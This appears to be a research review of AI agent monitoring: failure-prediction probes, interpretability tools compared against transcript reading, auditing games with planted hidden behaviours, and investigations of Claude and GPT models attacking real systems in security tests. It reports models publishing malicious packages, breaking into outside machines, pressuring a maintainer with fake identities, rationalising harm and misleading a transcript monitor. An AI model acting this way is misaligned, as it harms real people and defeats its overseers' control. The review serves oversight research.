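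Results from command-line tasks give further support. Agents switched less often on these tasks, where their actions change files and make it harder to start afresh. Confidence halfway through a run predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 across three models. But this is also a pooled figure, and confidence may have reflected how hard each task was.

Li, Yu and colleagues compared two existing methods that use an agent's confidence to improve its answers to research questions. One makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence drops during a run. The other lets it finish and, if its final confidence is low, restarts it and tells it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models and on all three question sets they tested.

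### Learning what success looks like on one task

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) show that attempts at the same task can differ recognisably, at least once they are complete. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. They used a standard text encoder, not the agent's activations, to turn each action and observation into a list of numbers.

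They then trained simple classifiers separately for each task on about 33 labelled runs. On the remaining runs, the best classifiers had average AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of task. Each AUROC comes from a single task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain these results. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not help in the one setting they tested (0.906 with it, 0.910 without).

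Their own model, Precog-RM, needs fewer examples. It converts each run into a point, z, and averages the points of known successes and known failures on the same task to get two reference points. If d₁ is the distance from z to the success point and d₀ the distance to the failure point, the estimated probability of success is

p = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀))

A run at distance 1 from the success point and 2 from the failure point would get a 73% probability of success. With two examples of each outcome, Precog-RM did at least as well as the simple classifiers did with eight of each.

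Part of this success comes from reading complete runs, where the damage may already be visible. To test whether outcomes can be predicted earlier, Gill and colleagues trained a version on unfinished runs and stopped a run only when the predicted outcome had a probability above 90%. In customer service this stopped 45% of runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct. In function calling it stopped 37%, with 90% accuracy. For medical diagnosis the predictions were close to chance, probably because a model can often reach the diagnosis from its own knowledge, whatever tests it orders. These accuracies are not within-task AUROCs, and high accuracy is easier to achieve when most attempts at a task end the same way.

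The method's main limitation is that it needs labelled attempts at the same task. Developers who repeatedly train an agent on the same tasks have these, but an operator who assigns a new task does not. The method also transferred poorly to types of task absent from its training.

### Detecting a missed tool call

A monitor can also be designed to predict a single mistake instead of the outcome of the whole run. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features read from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each action. One probe predicts whether the step requires a tool, such as a lookup of financial data. The other predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk, where high-risk actions include logging in and sending messages.

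The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half of these steps required a tool. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. On held-out data, the probe gave a false alert on 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

The risk probe correctly identified 49 of 69 high-risk tool calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. These figures are more useful than its overall accuracy, which was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. Most tool calls are low-risk, so always predicting "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%.

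Tatsat and Shater chose sparse-autoencoder features so that a reviewer could see the reason for an alert, although probes on raw activations were more accurate on the held-out data. Some feature labels are informative, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication" for risk in Gemma. But the top feature for tool need in GPT-OSS is labelled "mathematical expressions, numbers", and a reviewer could not tell from that why the agent needed a tool.

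When the researchers deleted the ten most important features, the GPT-OSS probe changed its answer on 4 of 10 steps. Deleting 200 features changed the Gemma probe's answer on only 1 of 10. Because they deleted the features from the probe's input, not the running model, the test shows what the probe relies on but doesn't show what makes the agent call a tool.

On a different benchmark, the tool-need probe still correctly identified whether a tool was needed on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The agents were much worse at avoiding unnecessary tool calls. Gemma, for example, called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that didn't need one. It could therefore be useful to pause when the probe disagrees with the agent's planned action.

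*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports higher scores, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, but its probe predicts whether a task requires a tool. The probe uses activations from before the model writes anything. Because the paper counts a tool as necessary if the model fails the task without one, the probe is predicting which tasks are too hard for the model alone.

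### Why the studies disagree

The main results differ in what the predictor reads, which runs it has to tell apart and how much of the run it sees.

| Study | Predictor reads | Comparison | AUROC during the run | AUROC on complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | activations | across tasks | up to 0.86 after round 1 | not tested |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | activations | same task | about 0.51 over turns 1 to 10 | not tested |
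| Srinivasan and colleagues | text | same task | 0.50 at 20,000 tokens | not tested |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | stated confidence | across tasks | 0.60 halfway | 0.85 |
| Gill and colleagues | actions and observations, with labelled attempts | same task | accuracy only | 0.77 to 0.95 |

The choice of metric explains some but not all of the gap between the two activation studies. On the Laguna runs, the pooled AUROC was only about 0.11 higher than the within-task AUROC. Ruan and colleagues' probes ranked tasks far better than the pooled Laguna result, so differences in the environments or the models must also contribute to the gap.

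Model size is a plausible factor. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used features of visible behaviour to predict failures in 17 models, and found that failures were harder to predict for more capable models (a correlation of −0.66). The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues tested only small models, which may fail in obvious ways, such as misunderstanding the instructions from the start. If this pattern holds, early warnings will work worst for the most capable agents, which are the ones organisations most want to delegate to.

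In a large set of coding runs by older Llama models, the within-task AUROC also depended on timing, rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The rise that Ruan and colleagues saw in WebShop may likewise mean that the activations came to reflect how the run was going. But an agent also learns more about a task as it works, for instance from its first search results, so the probe may instead have become better at recognising hard tasks. Ruan and colleagues' data include several attempts at each task, so a within-task comparison could help distinguish between these explanations.

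### What it is worth to know that a task is hard

Recognising hard tasks is useful if the operator can act on it before the run. In the Django example, giving the harder task to a person and the easier one to the agent would avoid nine of the agent's ten failures and lose only one of its ten successes. Pooled AUROC is the relevant measure for that decision.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the value of this information by replaying recorded runs under a fixed budget of 2 million tokens. Qwen solved 53 tasks on average when they took the tasks in turn, and about 167 when they ordered them by another model's success rate, adjusted for token use. That was close to the 173 solved with Qwen's own success rates, because much the same tasks were hard for both models. However, they took token use from complete records, which an operator would not have for new tasks. Without any record of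 earlier attempts, a predictor based on the task description and the repository had a pooled AUROC of only about 0.6.

Stopping runs early was much less useful. When a policy already chose tasks well, adding a behaviour-based monitor slightly reduced the average number of tasks solved, though the difference could have been due to chance. In simulations on the Laguna runs, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to improve results with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million.

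Restarting a run has a similar problem, because the new attempt has to repeat work with less of the budget left. In 216 of 224 configurations, Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting runs continue solved more tasks at lower cost than restarting them. Their monitor chose which runs to restart better than random selection did, but almost entirely because it avoided restarting runs on easy tasks. Restarting can help if the agent keeps its earlier work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% by offering the agent its earlier code edits when it restarted, while restarting from nothing gave 66.8%.

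These comparisons are based on tokens and solved tasks, so the thresholds do not apply to agents that can do lasting harm. If a failed run might delete customer records, an operator could accept many unnecessary stops to prevent one failure. But at a within-task AUROC of 0.50, a monitor stops successful and failing attempts at a task equally often, so it adds protection only by keeping the agent away from hard tasks.

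## Do tools that read a model's internals beat reading the transcript?

A probe gives a risk score, but some newer tools turn activations into words that an analyst can read to work out why a model did something. However, the analyst already has the transcript (the prompt and the model's response) and can often guess the cause from that.

*Would this change your answer?* tests whether such tools improve on the guess, on behaviour that nobody planted in the models. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to establish what caused it.

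### Finding causes by editing prompts

CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, screens the responses for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows it. The investigator then runs 10 to 15 experiments, each of which changes the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. From 4,714 prompts, this produced 1,408 investigations of Google's Gemma-3-27B.

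One of them concerned a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57%. Removing all the surrounding code made little difference (93%, compared with 87% originally). Gemma was apparently relying on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

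The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. They discarded the cases in between, which keeps most sampling noise out of the labels. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt will often differ by 10 points by chance. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth testing.

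### Three tools and a transcript

The researchers tested sparse autoencoders and two kinds of tool that produce prose. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked about a model's instructions, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activations. To ask about an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

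h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added part as large as h, whichever layer v comes from.

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One describes an activation h in a text z, and the other, AR, tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

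‖h − AR(z)‖²

so a description does well if it preserves the information in the activation. Their autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions also contained many false details about the input, so they advise reading them for themes that recur across several words.

Tools like these can look informative when they only repeat the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. CHIVE therefore measured how much the tools improved the predictions of a model that already had the transcript. In the baseline condition, its main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also query one tool up to five times.

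No tool improved the predictions for either model studied, Gemma-3-27B (1,294 claims) or Qwen3-8B (1,497 claims). The table gives AUROCs for Gemma, including results with two other predictors.

| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
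| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools did change Opus's predictions. With the transcript alone, Opus was right about 73% of the claims where the edit mattered and 74% of those where it did not. When it also had the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, it was right about 63% and 81%, and its overall accuracy fell from roughly 73.5% to 71.5%. The descriptions made Opus more likely to predict that an edit had no effect, but no better at telling which edits mattered.

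To check whether the predictor was using the tools badly, the researchers rewrote its instructions by hand and then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. They varied the number of queries from 2 to 10 and the positions read per query from 16 to 64. The resulting differences from the baseline AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every uncertainty range included zero. On short transcripts, they also tried giving the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token at once. None of these changes produced a detectable improvement, and neither did switching to transcripts in which Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning.

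### Cause and behaviour without the link

Each claim connects a feature of the prompt with a behaviour. The tools' outputs almost always described both, but a reader could usually see both in the transcript already. The predictor needed to know whether the feature caused the behaviour. A judge model read the natural-language descriptions for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the link for only 3 (0.6%). When the judge read the descriptions for every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, the share was still only 1.2%.

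Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the claims where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it did not. Used alone, the hints predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had identified that setting as the only place where the name appeared.

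### Success in auditing games

These tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor, human or AI, tries to find it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. In another game, where the model follows coded instructions that it will not reveal, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

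Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. AI auditors with a natural-language autoencoder could discover that the model had learned about these flaws, even without access to its training data, but sparse autoencoders did not help them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools much more broadly, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours and were trained not to confess. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. One model was built to be sceptical about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 of 16 with sparse-autoencoder features and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

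But two tools that don't read internals reached 15 of 16. They use a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Across all 56 models, the best tool of this kind raised the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, more than any tool that reads internals. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that read internals lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average. In these games, tools that read internals sometimes beat plain conversation but not a thorough search through inputs and outputs.

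### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

CHIVE suggests that narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept active where it does not belong. In the secret-word game, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. That strategy would not have explained Gemma's range error, because two parameter names already in the prompt caused it, so no concept would have looked out of place.

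Even among planted behaviours, the tools' success depends heavily on how researchers plant them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, so that stronger habits would not explain differences in detection. Activation oracles averaged 41.1% accuracy on models trained on the quirk directly, but only 16.3% on models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the direct training data has an unnatural style that leaves a recognisable trace. A fault that arises in ordinary training may leave no such trace, and the auditing games would then overstate how well the tools would detect it.

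*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, suggests that gradient methods, which estimate how strongly each input affects a decision, might do better. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as answering yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input had ten named fields, of which the rule used at most four. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others. When the models gave no explanations, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time without a tool, 74.9% with sparse-autoencoder features and 79.7% with a gradient method. When models had learned to explain their rules faithfully, asking them worked better than any tool (81.8%).

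Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores reflected which fields drove the decision, while the other readings mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input. The tools in CHIVE similarly described what was present but not what mattered. CHIVE did not test gradient methods, so it is unknown whether they would help with natural behaviour.

### How far the negative result reaches

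Most behaviours in the CHIVE test were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. About 91% of the prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and only the other 9% involved tools or system instructions. Responses in the main test were at most 500 tokens long, far shorter than many agents' runs. CHIVE also excludes behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, including the rare failures that ordinary testing is most likely to miss.

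The predictors could read the model's activations but not alter them, because altering them would almost amount to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This restriction rules out methods such as steering. It also makes the test somewhat artificial, since anyone who can query the model can run the experiment and get the answer. The test is meant to stand in for cases where nobody can check.

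In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the test fair and the result a reason to trust the tools less, but says it did not test the strongest case for them. That case rests on questions that are hard to settle from inputs and outputs, such as whether a model refrained from causing harm only because it silently suspected a test. Answering this by editing the prompt would require a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, and such scenarios are hard to build.

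Some evidence suggests that the tools can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The signs tended to be rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. These findings do not establish that the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic uses such readings to assess new models and investigate real incidents, but the summary of *Would this change your answer?* recommends treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

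Given only a description of a behaviour, language models can sometimes guess the cause that a tool found. This weakens another argument for the tools, that they suggest causes an analyst would not have considered. CHIVE examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause. It described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

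A probe trained for one question may add more than a general-purpose description. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues assembled nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor that read a model's reasoning did poorly out of distribution. Probes often did better than such monitors, but so did a simple word-frequency method that reads only text. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from training on labelled examples rather than from access to activations.

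### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model read one of its own transcripts, then a claim that a certain edit would change its behaviour, and answered yes or no. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its gains could not come from copying a stronger investigator.

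They then tested both models on a task absent from the training data, predicting whether removing an opinion or cue from a prompt would change their answer. Some prompts asked whether a person in an online post had behaved badly and included the user's own opinion. Others were exam questions with a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed answer. Each cell below shows how often the model predicted a change when its answer would change, followed by how often it predicted a change when its answer would stay the same.

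| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

Training helped in all four cases, though the larger model still missed most of the changes. Both models improved substantially on new CHIVE claims, including claims from simulated conversations designed to draw out misbehaviour. On these claims, their AUROCs came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

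The improvement does not seem to come from self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. A developer could therefore use only records of experiments on an agent to train a separate model that predicts how the agent will respond to changes, though someone would still have to propose each change.

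A model that could name the cause itself would be more useful, but training on full explanations gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a cue had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model did not improve. When other models used the trained explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weaker predictors improved and the stronger ones got worse. The explanations confidently proposed specific edits but were often wrong about them.

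## What did explanation methods find after Claude models broke into real systems?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations and people during security tests. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and most of the agents were among the most capable available at the time. Investigators then applied many of the methods described so far to the recorded runs, which in Anthropic's case each took between 10 and 34 hours.

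### The Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents and seven runs. In each run, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

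Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all run by security companies that scan new packages, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a company's database. An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the target machine down, and it broke into an unrelated system while looking for it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. It then broke into an outside machine.

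Anthropic first described three of these incidents on 30 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic explained them by saying that the misconfiguration had led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

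It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The July and September explanations predict different behaviour. If a model attacks a real system only because it honestly believes the system is simulated, good evidence that the system is real should stop the attack.

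### Judging the evidence out of context

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the original run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only 1% of actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address the question for the other 27%.

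Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates its bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model had no need to comment. The original had also read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, which justified some scepticism.

The equivalent test of the internal research model is a fairer comparison, because it covers a period when that model was investigating whether the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real system. The original model judged that 31% pointed to a real system and 38% to a simulation, and that 24% was ambiguous. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this period, the model again wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, so its original mistake was not a fluke.

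### Questioning a paused run

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. It should have risen, because evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout.

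The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Questioning revealed a different problem in Opus 4.7, which said in 89% of answers that the company it was attacking was real, but in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. This is only weak evidence about what it believed during the attack, because a pointed question can suggest its own answer, and Anthropic found that the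 wording of questions did affect what the models said.

### Replaying an edited transcript

Resampling tests a model's actions without relying on its account of them. The researchers cut the transcript just before an important decision, change one thing (a counterfactual edit), and let the model continue many times. For longer replays, another Claude model imitates the tools' outputs. A classifier then counts how often the model still takes the harmful action. But everything before the edit stays in place, so a model may misbehave in a replay partly because it is continuing what it had already begun.

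In replays of Mythos 5, the researchers inserted hints that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. With these hints, the share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real, just before it committed to publishing the package, rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%, which counts against the July reading.

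A clear statement had a much larger effect. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model dropped its original plan in every replay, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The model did change its behaviour once it could no longer explain away the evidence that it was on the real internet.

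Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of edit.

| Edit to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Replays in which it still accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice in the system's output that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

In nearly all of the 23%, the model only read pages or data. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, presumably because the model already believed it was. The model had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and evidence against that assumption usually stopped the attack. An unmistakable sign that the system was real would therefore probably not have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, though someone who knew only about Mythos 5 might have tried it.

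In the original run, the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic had seen this as reassuring, but the replays suggest that it was partly luck. Restarted from the same moment and allowed up to ten more actions, the model stood down in only 5.5% of replays. If each further stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

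1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 43%

But if the same bias affects every decision, a model that has not stopped may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

The rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. It rose to 100% when they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Like Mythos 5, the model reliably stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

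### The momentum effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between that message and the replayed decision.

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
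| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A single turn removed much of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. The model may tend to continue what it is already doing, or any instruction may lose force as newer text follows it, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Putting the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder would help to tell them apart.

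Either way, a model that obeys a restriction in a short test may not obey it hours later. This matters because operators usually set limits at the start of a run, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. However, Anthropic tested gaps of only three turns, and models may follow a limit in the original instructions more reliably than a message inserted halfway through.

### What the activations added

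The researchers also examined the models' activations, mainly with natural-language autoencoders. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

A second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles the typical activation before a given word, gave similar results. It registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express.

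Such descriptions can contain false details. Another reason for caution is that the model was looking at real websites, so a description of a payment page as real may reflect what was on the page rather than a belief about whether the page was part of the exercise. The CHIVE experiments showed a similar gap between describing a transcript and identifying causes. Anthropic also gives no baseline for how often simulated systems are described as real.

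The autoencoders also suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the description may only restate the text, because in these answers the model really was arguing that its situation was simulated, and it probably would have continued.

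The researchers asked the internal research model whether it would take its next step if it knew the target was real. In 210 answers it said no but carried on with the task, and the autoencoders showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these. They showed no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This small comparison makes the signal more credible, but the signal was still absent from 95% of the answers where the researchers were looking for it.

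The evidence for biased reasoning therefore comes mainly from the isolated tool outputs, the questions and the replays. Without the activation readings, Anthropic would have had less evidence of hidden doubt but could have reached much the same conclusion.

### How biased reasoning misled a monitor

A model's written reasoning can also make a monitor worse at catching misbehaviour. Anthropic tested a monitor, based on Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

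The internal research model's run is a reason not to simply hide the reasoning from the monitor. The monitor flagged that run only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. The model's tool calls and their results looked much like an ordinary exercise and did not trigger a flag. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would raise more false alarms.

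### The UK incident

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

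AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident from an edited summary. When a run grows too long for a model to process, the model replaces the earlier record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed misleading words, such as "persona" for a real person. They also added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with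 the exercise and that the internet was real. In some replays they let the model continue with simulated tools, and in others they questioned it.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

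This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the original plan. Timing and position may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool output, before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Järviniemi and colleagues put the clarifications in a summary of earlier work, when the model was about to carry out an attack it had already prepared. If so, the momentum effect would explain both results, but neither team tested this directly.

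Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their words and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

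Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers observed no invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Careless mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions, so the pattern suggests that the need to complete the task was shaping the reasoning. The researchers had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training and describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

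### The failure region

The incidents have enough in common to suggest a failure region.

| Incident | Why the target could seem permitted | Was there a permitted solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | The model was told that it had no internet access | Unclear, since publishing the package may have been the intended route |
| Internal research model | It took neighbouring systems for other competitors' targets | Not after its target shut down |
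| Opus 4.7 | The real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | The model failed to find one in about 1,800 actions |
| Early Opus 4.6 | It took outside machines for part of the exercise | Not after it made its target unreachable |
| Mythos 5, AISI | It took a real maintainer for part of the exercise | Yes, but some prompts misled it into believing there was none |

The region consists of long security tasks in which an agent has found no permitted solution, has mixed evidence about whether the systems it can reach are real or permitted targets, and has already begun to act against them. A tester could build new tasks that fit this description.

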